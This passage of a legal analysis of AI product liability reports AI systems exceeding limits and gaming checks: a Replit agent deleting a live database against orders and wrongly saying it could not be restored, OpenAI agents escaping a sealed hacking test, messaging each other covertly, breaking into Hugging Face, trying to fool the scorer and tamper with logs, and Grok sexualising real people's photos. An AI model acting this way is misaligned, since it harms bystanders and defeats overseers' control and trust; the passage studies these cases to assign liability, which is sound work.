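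Autopilot's overall safety record is also hard to interpret. Tesla claimed in a safety report that cars using Autopilot were far safer than cars without it, but the claimants said the report misrepresented the accident rates. Even accurate figures could mislead. If people use Autopilot mostly on highways, as the manual advises, it is used in easier conditions than average. Attentive drivers also correct many of its errors, so its record partly reflects their driving.

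Legal scholars including Geistfeld, Janal and Wagner have proposed judging whether systems that drive without human help are defective by their average performance rather than by the failure of one car. Every car runs the same software, so the fleet is like a single driver with a very long record, and nobody expects a driver never to crash. Stricter liability could also keep safer cars off the road. In an economic model by Dawid and Muehlheusser, it can slow overall improvements in autonomous vehicle safety.

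### A safer car that hits parked vans

Suppose a fully automated car has the following record. All the figures are invented, and show deaths per billion miles.

| Cause of the crash | Average drivers | Attentive drivers | Automated car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drink, sleepiness, speeding or distraction | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Hazards that are hard for anyone | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Failure to recognise a parked van in plain view | 0 | 0 | 2 |
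| Total | 10 | 3 | 4 |

The car causes 60% fewer deaths than average drivers, so it passes a test that compares its overall performance with theirs. It does slightly worse than attentive drivers, and it drives into parked vans in broad daylight, which no attentive person would do.

Now suppose that a software update would prevent the two deaths involving vans, but would sometimes make the car brake for shadows, causing half a death per billion miles. If each life is worth $10 million, the net 1.5 lives saved are worth $15 million, more than the update's $5 million cost. Under risk-utility balancing, the car is defective without the update despite its good overall record, at least if jurors judge the missing feature rather than the whole car.

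If braking for shadows would instead cause three deaths, the update would do more harm than good. The car would pass the risk-utility test without it, although it would still hit parked vans. Tesla defended the limits on its emergency braking in much the same way.

Jurors applying the consumer test might find both versions of the car defective, since they need no expert to tell them that a car should not drive into a parked van. That finding would not take the car off the market, so it is less harsh than it seems, even if the only available fix would kill more people. At $10 million a death, paying for the two van deaths would cost $20 million per billion miles, or two cents a mile. The maker could add that to the price, and buyers would share a loss that otherwise falls on a few families. The argument is weaker if juries add large punitive damages, which could make a car that saves lives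 too expensive to sell.

Average performance also doesn't show who gets hurt. Some of the people who die in crashes caused by average drivers were drunk or speeding, while the two killed beside the vans might be bystanders. Overall performance is a good guide to whether the car should be on the road at all, but that doesn't make it a good reason to refuse compensation to someone the car hit beside a van.

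The maker could truthfully advertise this car as safer than the average driver. Many buyers would probably take that to mean the car is at least as good as a person at every part of driving, and would see no need to watch for parked vans.

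## Grok's sexualised images of people who never agreed to them

In late December 2025, Elon Musk's social network X gave users a quick way to alter photographs with the chatbot Grok, developed by Musk's AI company xAI (since renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence). Many users had Grok edit photographs to undress real people, mostly women and sometimes children. These users got what they asked for, and xAI's product choices made this possible. The people harmed were those in the photographs, who had neither built Grok nor asked it for anything.

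### Counting the images

The best-known estimate is that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. It comes from *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Its researchers randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made in that time. They classed 12,995 of the sample, or 65%, as sexualised and scaled up the result, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Red Hot Cyber reports that an OpenAI model sorted the images and people then checked every image of a child.

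The figure for children is less precise than the total, because 23,000 out of 4.6 million corresponds to only about 100 images in the sample. Chance alone could make it wrong by a fifth in either direction.

Other counts are lower. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 1.8 million images, or 41%, sexualised women. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that the researcher Genevieve Oh found about 6,700 sexualised images an hour over one day, while the campaign group's estimate averages 11,400 an hour. None of these figures is a count of victims, because a sexualised image may show an invented person or someone who agreed to it, and one woman's photograph may be the source of many images.

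### Restrictions, investigations and lawsuits

The feature appeared on X on December 29. The company limited it to paying users on January 9 and added restrictions on undressing people on January 14, according to Newswav. Virginia's attorney general, who is suing the company, says the limit to paying users "simply made that generation profitable". AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) reports that he also alleges users could still make such images through Grok's separate app and website after the January 14 restrictions. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit AI-generated images still on Grok.

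Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily banned Grok. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X in January that could lead to a fine of 10% of X's worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Ofcom (2026) published an update on the investigation in October. California's attorney general has also been investigating since January.

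The European Commission is examining whether X met its duty to identify and reduce the risks of its service. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that X did not assess Grok in any of its three annual risk reports. In one of them, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material on its platform as a "low risk item".

The main American lawsuits are these:

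- A group of women have brought a proposed class action in a federal court in California over images of themselves. In September 2026 the judge refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.
- In another proposed class action, a survivor of child sexual abuse alleges that Grok used photographs of her to generate new illegal images. Robins-Early (2026), in *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk’s AI chatbot used photos*, reports that Musk has denied knowing of "any naked underage images" from Grok.
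- Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued in New York. The company sued her in Texas, arguing that she had broken its terms of service by suing elsewhere, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*.
- Baltimore sued in March 2026, and Oregon and Virginia sued on November 23, all under consumer protection laws.

The courts have so far ruled on procedure, not on whether Grok was defective. Even if they treat Grok as a product, strict liability may be a poor fit for these cases, because it mostly covers physical injuries and most of the people in the images suffered humiliation and fear. The states instead accuse the companies of misleading consumers about Grok's safeguards. The two design tests are still useful for judging the product, whatever damages a particular victim could recover.

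### What the policies banned and the product allowed

X had a "zero tolerance" policy on child sexual exploitation, and xAI's policies also prohibited it. At the start of January, X's safety account warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. The company said the users responsible were "deliberately violating our Terms of Service and working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards" (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*).

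The product was much more permissive than these policies. xAI offered a "spicy" mode for sexualised video clips and had advertised Grok from the start as willing to answer "spicy questions" that other AI systems reject. Virginia alleges that, in its standing instructions, xAI put few limits on sexual content, told Grok to "assume good intent", and said that words suggesting youth did not necessarily mean a person was under age. Vergnolle cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

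The verdict under the developer-intent standard depends on which of these counts as xAI's intention:

| Evidence of intent | Verdict on Grok |
|---|---|
| The written policies and terms of service | Misuse, because users broke the rules |
| The "spicy" mode, the marketing and the permissive instructions | A design choice, because Grok did what xAI had built it to do |
| The company's statement that its protections are meant to refuse such requests | Misalignment, if Grok complied when users simply asked |

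The choice between these verdicts depends partly on how hard it was for users to get the images. If they had to defeat real safeguards, the case looks like what DeepMind calls misuse. But Vergnolle writes that simple requests were enough, and users are unlikely to have defeated serious safeguards 190 times a minute for 11 days.

The answer may also differ for adults and children. Musk joined in the trend and promoted it at one point, according to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026), so it is hard to call the images of adults in revealing clothes an accident. There is much less reason to think anyone at xAI wanted sexualised images of children, which made up about 0.5% of Grok's images by the campaign group's estimate. Grok may fairly be called "misaligned" for producing these, although a company can expect a result without wanting it.

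Oregon cites xAI's own reports as evidence that the company knew of the danger. Starting in 2025, xAI submitted more than 135,000 reports of suspected child exploitation to a national tip line. Reports from xAI and X together rose from 116,850 in December to 220,234 in January. Better detection also increases the number of reports, which weakens this evidence, but the reports still make it hard for xAI to argue that nobody could have foreseen the problem.

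### When the user is satisfied

The users who requested the images had no reason to complain. A search for users' worsening moods, like the one OpenAI ran on ChatGPT conversations, would probably have missed nearly all of these cases. Grok may even have been aligned under Christiano's definition, since it was apparently trying to do what its user wanted. If xAI wanted a permissive image editor that would attract users, Grok also did what its developer intended.

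Grok's behaviour therefore doesn't count as a failure under a definition that considers only those two parties. It does under the four-party model in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, because Grok favoured the user far too much at the expense of someone else. It also counts as a failure under the definition used by Bengio and colleagues, which includes the intentions of society.

The consumer-expectations test can cover many of the people in the photographs, because they were themselves users of X. Somebody who posts a holiday photograph on X surely doesn't expect Grok to undress her because a stranger asked, and jurors don't need an expert to tell them that. In January a group of attorneys general asked xAI to let X users control whether Grok could edit their content, according to the U.S. Virgin Islands Department of Justice's *Attorney General Gordon C. Rhea Demands Action from xAI*.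 A woman who has never used X would have to rely on bystanders' right to recover.

The test would give the wrong answer if a court considered only the expectations of the person making the request, because that person expected a sexualised image and received one.

### Foreseeable misuse

A maker has to design for what people will predictably do with its product, including things it has told them not to do. Crashing is not a car's intended use, but it is predictable, so Soule could sue over how her Camaro's wheel collapsed in a crash. In California, misuse is a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it.

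Deliberate wrongdoing by someone else doesn't automatically excuse the maker either. Under section 449 of the Restatement (Second), a defendant whose conduct is careless because of the danger that a third person will act in a certain way remains responsible if that person does so, even if the act is a crime. That rule concerns negligence, but courts have applied similar reasoning to products. In *Price v. Blaine Kern Artista* (1995), an entertainer was wearing an oversized mask of George Bush when someone pushed him, and the weight of the mask injured his neck. The Supreme Court of Nevada let his claim proceed because jurors might find it foreseeable that a caricature of a politician would provoke someone.

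Under the Restatement (Third), makers don't have to guard against every conceivable abuse, and a precaution's benefits must outweigh its drawbacks. In *Elsroth v. Johnson & Johnson* (1988), a federal judge in New York rejected a claim over Tylenol capsules that a stranger had poisoned with cyanide. The poisoning was foreseeable because it had happened before, but the package already had several tamper-resistant features, and no package can stop every determined poisoner.

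According to xAI, Grok had safeguards that determined criminals got around, which would make it similar to the Tylenol package. In July 2026 xAI sued Terry Harwood, a South Carolina man it accuses of crafting requests to defeat those safeguards (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*). If that is true, his case alone is little evidence against the design. Virginia's account makes Grok more like a package with no seal. It alleges that the company "stripped out industry-standard safeguards", while most major developers designed their products to prevent such images.

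### The cost of a filter

Oregon says Grok lacked several precautions, including adequate testing before release by people who try to provoke bad behaviour, and filters on requests and finished images. The company now says that it screens every request before generating an image and checks every output. Either it already had these filters in December and they worked badly, or it left out a precaution that it later found practicable.

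The invented chatbot's safeguard discussed earlier wrongly refused 62,500 requests for each grave harm it prevented. A filter on Grok would wrongly refuse far fewer. Of the sampled Grok images, 65% were sexualised. Suppose only one in ten of those showed a real person who had not agreed, an invented figure that may well be too low. A filter that blocked every sexualised image would then refuse nine harmless images for each harmful one. One person's public humiliation surely matters more than nine users' enjoyment of pictures they could probably find elsewhere. A filter that blocked only sexualised edits of real people would refuse even fewer harmless requests.

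xAI would do better if jurors weighed Grok's benefits as a whole. By Oregon's figures, about 117 million people a month were using its AI features by the end of March 2026, most of them presumably for ordinary purposes. But a user can ask Grok about history without having an image editor that undresses people, so this comparison would excuse a danger that has nothing to do with the benefit.

### Users' responsibility and permissive tools

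The company argues that the people who make these images are responsible for them. They are, and making sexual images of children is a serious crime. People don't blame a pencil maker for a cruel drawing, and they have long been able to make fake nudes with ordinary photo-editing software.

But Grok, unlike a pencil, makes the image itself, so users no longer need the skill and time that used to limit such images. Its account on X also posted the results in public. Without Grok, many users probably wouldn't have bothered to find a specialised website, though some would have. A court can hold the company responsible without excusing the users, by dividing the fault as the jury did between McGee and Tesla. Lawsuits against users are a very slow remedy. The company has brought at least three, compared with an estimated 3 million images.

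A better objection is that rules against harmful images can also suppress harmless ones. A Minnesota law that took effect in August 2026 bans tools that let users create realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts when the original photograph doesn't show them. The penalty is up to $500,000 for each use. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) points out that the ban applies regardless of consent and could even cover people who edit photographs of themselves. The American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota supported an earlier version but opposed the final law, although it accepts that such images can injure the people in them.

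A federal judge refused in September to block Minnesota's ban on "nudified" images, finding that the balance of interests "weighs heavily in favor of the state", according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. An appeals court put the law on hold on October 2 while xAI argues that it violates free speech, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

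These are good reasons to write a narrower law, but they don't justify leaving out the safeguards. Risk-utility balancing is more lenient than Minnesota's ban because jurors can take into account the harmless images that a filter would block. It may still make companies refuse too many requests, since they would be liable for harmful images but not for wrongful refusals. The attorneys general's proposal to give X users control over edits of their content would hardly restrict consenting adults, but it would not protect someone whose photograph another person uploads.

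## AI agents that exceed their instructions

Grok's users asked for the images that humiliated other people, but AI agents can also do harm that nobody requested, because they work through many steps on their own and any step can go beyond the task. In July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's database, harming its own user. In May and June 2026 OpenAI's agents filled a disused German wiki with thousands of posts, which caused no injury that anyone has been able to measure. In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a hacking test harmed bystanders by breaking into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

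### Replit's deleted database

Replit sells a service that builds software from written requests. Its agent ran on other companies' language models, so Replit was mainly a deployer. Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs a community for software founders, spent several days building an app with the agent. According to his posts on X, he had told it to change nothing without his permission. It then deleted the app's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It also told him that he could not restore the data, but he did.

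The agent wrote afterwards that it had "panicked" and ignored his instructions. This account is weak evidence of what happened inside the model, because a language model asked to explain a failure will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true, and this agent had just been wrong about the backup.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never be possible. Within days the company began separating the database the agent works on from the one customers depend on. It also promised a mode in which the agent can only plan and discuss.

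This case is easier to judge than that of the spreadsheet macro, whose user had asked for something to be deleted. The agent disobeyed its user's plain instruction, which Replit wanted it to follow. Jurors need no expert to know that someone who tells a tool to change nothing expects it to obey. Separating the two databases is ordinary practice, and Replit's speed in doing it suggests that the cost was modest. A 1974 California decision, *Ault v. International Harvester*, allows jurors in strict liability cases to hear about such later improvements. Lemkin would still have had little to sue over, since he got his data back.

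### Posts on a German wiki

Outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts, under more than 3,700 names, on a wiki for German software developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents were working on timed tasks that involved looking things up on the web. They used the wiki to pass each other answers and links, and some tried to predict the next questions.

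The agents began posting on May 24. In June a moderator noticed and started deleting the posts, and they put up backup pages. Visits from OpenAI's network began on June 21, and the posting stopped the next day. OpenAI acknowledged the episode only in September, after the researchers published their findings. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that the company's leaders had known for weeks.

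### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent had to exploit a flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the model mainly responsible as a research model that the company never meant to release. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some may have no solution.

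The agents were supposed to work alone, without the internet. They found ways to leave each other messages and to get online, and then looked for answers on other companies' systems. At Hugging Face, they ran commands on dozens of servers and obtained some private data. They also attacked OpenAI itself and gained full control of one of its research clusters. About 93% of the tasks they discussed in their messages were among the 198 that no model had solved.

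Three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents' behaviour. Two were from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the third was from Redwood Research and was working with METR. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) states that OpenAI made no redactions important to its conclusions other than those noted in the report. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board. Within four hours, the agents had a method of cheating that worked across the whole test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it, and also tried to tamper with logs.

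This effort gained the agents nothing. Some had read online that the scoring system would check how they had found an answer, but OpenAI's version did not. Many had the correct answer days before they stopped attacking Hugging Face.

Some agents refused to take part. One wrote that the participating agents' conduct was "clearly unethical", and others tried to stop the transfer of private data. The same training had produced agents that behaved quite differently in the same situation, so a developer that tested only a few might have seen nothing wrong.

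### Three incidents without one common victim

| | Replit | German wiki | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who suffered | A user | Hardly anyone, apart from a moderator who had to clean up | Hugging Face, some of its customers and OpenAI |
| Developer intent | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| User expectation | Fails | No user to consult | No user to consult |
| Risk-utility | Probably fails | Uncertain, because the direct harm was so small | Probably fails |

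All three failures are easy to identify by developer intent. OpenAI expressed its intent in the design of the Hugging Face agents' test, which gave them no internet access or way to communicate. Those restrictions require much less interpretation than a general statement of values. The agents' written reasoning is also some evidence for DeepMind's condition that the system must know what it is doing, since several agents noted that they were probably exceeding the task.

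Developers mostly intend the agents that customers use to follow the customers' instructions. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, written for firms that build on its models, describes checking, before or after a consequential action such as a destructive change, whether an agent is interpreting the user's instructions properly. Lemkin's complaint about Replit concerned an agent's failure to follow instructions when taking such an action.

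The training makes it harder to judge whether OpenAI's agents were misaligned. One training run that contributed to the research model reinforced complicated cheating, which became more common during the run. The agents therefore did roughly what training had rewarded, as ChatGPT had when it flattered people. But OpenAI profited from the flattery, at least for a while, and it almost certainly did not want its own research cluster attacked.

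The user-expectation standard adds nothing to developer intent in the wiki and Hugging Face cases, because the only people who had given the agents tasks were staff at OpenAI, the developer. Hugging Face and the wiki's moderator surely didn't expect what the agents did, but neither was using them.

### What containment would have cost

OpenAI already had software that monitored its models' written reasoning during many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not during this test. OpenAI reports that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Extending the monitoring to one more set of tests would mainly have required computing power.

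That evidence is weaker than it looks because OpenAI had by then used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitor. The July version might have missed more. Jurors who judged the design by what OpenAI could have known in July would want to know how well that version worked.

OpenAI could also have kept the safeguards it gives its public models. In later tests, the instructions and controls used in ChatGPT made the model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. But OpenAI ran the original test to learn what its models could do and which safeguards they would need, and it would have learned less with the safeguards on.

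Better isolation doesn't have this drawback, because a model's hacking ability can be tested on a target inside a sealed environment. OpenAI had left a narrow connection to the outside so that agents could install software. To close it, engineers would have had to supply the software in advance, which is tedious but manageable. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that many security experts think basic controls could have prevented many of these incidents.

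OpenAI's best reply is that it had tested the isolated environment and couldn't have repaired the flaws the agents used to get out, because nobody had known about them. However, OpenAI was testing the models' skill at exploiting software, so it had more reason than most companies to plan for unknown flaws.

After the break-in, OpenAI paused some training and kept its largest planned run on hold, at what it called "significant cost". These delays resulted mostly from acting late, although a company might cite them to show that containment is expensive. The relevant comparison is with the cost of monitoring and isolation before July.

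In the wiki case, whether a precaution was justified depends on what counts as harm. About 17,000 unwanted posts on a dead website would justify only a very cheap one. If the posts also made a later break-in more likely, or were an early sign of one, preventing them was worth far more, but a court compensating the wiki's owner would have no reason to count that extra value.

### What bystanders can recover

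When the American Law Institute wrote section 402A in 1965, it took no position on whether people other than users and consumers could rely on it. *Elmore v. American Motors* settled the question for California four years later by allowing people in an oncoming car to sue the maker of the station wagon that hit them. The Restatement (Third) refers to harm to "persons", so a bystander's right to sue is no longer very controversial.

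*Elmore* did not settle whose expectations determine whether a product is defective. The station wagon in that case had apparently lost its drive shaft, which neither its driver nor a bystander would expect. The question matters when a product suits its users but endangers other people. In *Ewen v. McLean Trucking* (1985), a case about a pedestrian hit by a truck, the Supreme Court of Oregon held that the test was what an ordinary buyer or user of the truck would expect, not what a pedestrian would. Such bystanders do better under risk-utility balancing, which counts their injuries like anyone else's.

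The kind of loss is a greater obstacle for Hugging Face. The people in the oncoming car in *Elmore* suffered physical injuries. Hugging Face instead had to investigate the attack and secure its systems, and found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI has stressed that the events did not affect its own customers' data, but the five datasets belonged to Hugging Face's customers, who had no involvement in OpenAI's test.

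A negligence claim doesn't require a product, but courts are also wary of allowing one for purely financial losses. In 2015 gas began leaking from a storage site near Los Angeles, thousands of residents moved out, and local businesses lost customers. The Supreme Court of California held in 2019 that the businesses could not recover their lost income in negligence. Hugging Face is better placed than those businesses were, because the agents entered its own servers. The owner of a small website that relied on Hugging Face and lost a day's trade would be in much the same position as the businesses.

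Hacking laws may not cover these cases because they generally depend on the hacker's state of mind. Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quotes the security researcher Marcus Hutchins as saying that the offence lies in *knowingly* hacking a website, and that OpenAI might not have intended to attack Hugging Face. If an employee had ordered the same attack, it would very likely have been a crime. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several US senators from both parties want the makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when someone misuses these systems.

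### A model that nobody could buy

Strict products liability also requires that the product be sold or otherwise distributed, so it may not apply to the research model, which OpenAI neither sold nor gave to anyone. In *Greenman*, the court made a manufacturer liable for an article that it "places on the market". Restatement (Third) similarly covers businesses that sell or otherwise distribute products.

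Strict liability doesn't always require a sale. In *Delaney v. Towmotor* (1964), a federal appeals court applied it to a forklift truck that the manufacturer had lent to a stevedoring company to try out. But Towmotor had given the forklift to another company, whereas only people working for OpenAI used the research model. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the company as having "released" an experimental model in July. If "released" means offered to the public, this is wrong by OpenAI's account. Whether the model was offered to the public could decide a product liability claim.

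The reasons for strict liability apply only partly here. Hugging Face was no more able to inspect the model than the people in the oncoming car were to inspect the station wagon, and probably less able. OpenAI could also spread the cost of an injury over the price of its other products. But courts developed the doctrine for goods that a maker invites the public to rely on, and OpenAI had not invited anyone to rely on this model.

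Strict liability for "ultrahazardous" activities fits an experiment better. It applies even if the company was careful, and it doesn't require anyone to have bought a product. In *Smith v. Lockheed Propulsion* (1967), Lockheed test-fired a large rocket motor, and neighbours complained that the vibrations had damaged their land. The California Court of Appeal treated the test as ultrahazardous. But an activity usually counts as ultrahazardous only if reasonable care can't make it safe. Convincing evidence from Hugging Face that monitoring would have stopped the agents would therefore weaken this claim and strengthen an ordinary negligence claim.

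### California's suit

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two legal theories other than product liability. The first is the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is public nuisance, which Xinhua explains as interference with rights that a community or a large number of people share.

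Under either theory, the state does not have to show that the model was a product, that anyone bought it, or what a user would expect. The fraud claim depends on whether what OpenAI told the public about its testing matched what it did. The state alleges that OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight but knowingly left out protections, and that it ignored or missed signs that agents had already got out. Under one test for an "unfair" practice, California courts weigh the practice's usefulness against its harm. Nuisance involves a similar balance, so the case still includes much of the risk-utility test used for defective products.

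OpenAI calls the attack misalignment, which places the fault in the model. The state rejects talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous in an environment they could escape. Both descriptions may be accurate, because the agents could have acted against OpenAI's intentions even though OpenAI had every reason to expect that some would, much as a company can foresee that people will misuse an image generator.

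The state and OpenAI also give different accounts of how OpenAI found out. According to the state, OpenAI says it learned from Hugging Face, days after the attack, that it had lost control. In OpenAI's published account, its own monitoring raised an alert on July 19, and staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion on July 16, three days before that alert, so neither account reflects well on OpenAI's monitoring.

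The state wants court orders that would make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. It also wants a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the company and its parent foundation. The complaint mentions more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI lost control of agents during testing. If a court counted 80 of these as one violation each by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. A count based on misleading statements to the public could be much higher, but the court orders are probably the more serious threat.

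*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's spokesman as objecting that the suit singles out his company for a problem every major AI lab has found. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which Public Citizen and two other nonprofits joined, already names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies as well as OpenAI. It relies on the same competition law as California's suit and cites, among other episodes, a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police. The claims in both suits are still allegations.

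### The European research exemption

The European Union's AI Act raises the same problem as *Greenman*. Article 2 excludes AI models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, as well as research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. In October 2026 The Next Web reported, in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, that the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. The article also reported that some lawyers think Article 2 exempts such testing from the Act.

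OpenAI's description of the research model partly supports that argument, because the company did not plan to release the model. But OpenAI also ran these tests to decide which safeguards its models need for deployment, so a regulator could argue that the purpose was not solely scientific. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is not an internal-only model, played a smaller part in the attack. If it was already on the market, the exemption for testing before release might not cover it.

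The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and Hugging Face's servers were a real-world setting. But the Act defines such testing as something a company does to gather data outside a laboratory, and OpenAI had meant to keep the agents inside one. Read literally, the law would cover a company that planned a careful public trial but not one that accidentally let a dangerous experiment escape. It would be strange if the legislators wanted that result, although they probably never considered that AI agents might leave a test environment on their own.

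### Reporting misalignment that injures nobody

OpenAI handled the Hugging Face case as a security incident and the wiki as a research finding. When it finally discussed the wiki publicly, OpenAI said that neither it nor the AI industry had a clear standard for reporting misalignment that doesn't look like a security incident. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard for Revealing AI Alignment* quotes the company as saying it is "past time" to set rules for sharing incidents as well as general properties of its models.

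Some reporting rules already existed. The Next Web points out that OpenAI had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The reports go to regulators, not the public. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also covers reporting "critical safety incidents", a term used in California's 2025 law on frontier AI. Most of the incidents that law lists involve death, injury or catastrophe. But a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring also counts, even if no one is injured, when it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

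The wiki posts fit none of these rules well, so OpenAI was largely right about the gap. On September 16 it published its own procedure in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. As Fried and Sabin describe it, any employee may flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams review it. OpenAI aims to publish ready cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, which often involve other organisations, take longer. An employee who loses an argument over whether to publish can appeal to senior leadership.

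OpenAI released six cases with the framework. Most had no obvious victim, and a rule that applied only after harm occurred would probably have missed all six. In one case, models hid mistakes and invented missing historical data during training. In another, agents uploaded a workbook to public websites despite instructions to use only local files.

The order of events in 2026 is the strongest reason for reporting departures from intent. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. The wiki posts began the same month. The attack on Hugging Face came about six weeks later and involved the same two behaviours on a larger scale. By OpenAI's account, the leaders who responded to a related security problem on July 5 didn't know about the message board. A duty to report in June would at least have required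 someone to write down what had happened and send it to people who might have seen the connection.

One objection to an intent standard is that it lets the company decide what it must report, because the company knows what it intended and can later describe that intent in its own favour. A developer that never told its agents to work separately would have no unauthorised communication to disclose. California alleges that OpenAI admitted to more than 80 losses of control but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua. Some of the others may be trivial or still under investigation, but outsiders cannot check. An appeal to senior leadership also offers little reassurance if, as Reuters reported, the leaders had kept the wiki incident quiet.

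Independent investigators could check some of this. According to The Decoder, METR wants them to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff. But investigators usually arrive only after someone has decided that an incident occurred.

A regulator could instead write the list of reportable events, such as an agent interfering with its own monitoring or communicating with agents it was supposed to be isolated from. This would still depend partly on the restrictions a company chose to impose, and a careless company's agents would have fewer to break. Companies would find it harder to avoid a rule about agents that use other people's systems without permission, because the developer can't give that permission. Hugging Face clearly had not given it. A wiki normally lets anyone edit, so the posts in May might not have counted as unauthorized use, but in June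 the moderator began deleting them and the agents made backups.

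## Whether breaking the developer's own rules makes a product defective

A company whose model breaks the company's rules may have to pay for the harm as well as report it. Courts mostly ignore a maker's intention when they judge a design, but a manufacturing defect is a departure from what the maker planned. If breaking its developer's rules counts as a manufacturing defect in a chatbot, an injured user could win without proving what ordinary people expect or that a safer design existed. She would mainly have to prove that the chatbot broke a rule and that this caused her injury.

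### Departures from the plan

Section 2(a) of the Restatement (Third), which Porter (2026) quotes in *Coates v. Ford Motor Company*, covers any product that "departs from its intended design even though all possible care was exercised" in making and marketing it. A bottler that inspects every bottle is therefore still liable when one explodes. The relevant intent is the maker's manifest intent, meaning the purpose shown by the product's design and specifications, so nobody has to find out what the engineers privately wanted.

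Section 3, which covers malfunctions, lets jurors infer a defect without knowing exactly what went wrong, if the accident is of a kind that defects ordinarily cause and later events, such as a bad repair, don't fully explain it. In one case that Porter cites, a coffee maker was new and its owner had used it only once, so jurors could decide whether its power cord was faulty. Manifest intent is also the Restatement's test for malfunctions, so a product malfunctions when it fails to do what its maker evidently meant it to do.

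Section 3 mostly applies when a manufacturing defect makes a product fail catastrophically and the accident destroys the evidence. But James Henderson, who drafted these rules with Aaron Twerski, points out in *Restatement Third, Torts* (Henderson, Patterson and colleagues, 1997) that the section isn't limited to manufacturing defects. Someone injured by an AI model could therefore try to use it even if a court treated the fault as a design defect.

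Porter, a federal appeals judge, applied section 3 narrowly in August 2026. Millentine Coates was driving a 14-year-old Ford Explorer in the U.S. Virgin Islands when, by her account, the airbags went off for no reason and she crashed into a hillside. The airbag control unit had recorded no crash. Her expert recommended taking the unit apart, but nobody did. Porter held that section 3 is for people who can't inspect the product, for instance because the accident destroyed it. He was predicting what the Virgin Islands' supreme court would decide, and courts elsewhere disagree on the point. He added that Coates would have lost anyway, because the car had been through three owners, several accidents and more than 93,000 miles, so the fault could easily have developed after Ford sold it.

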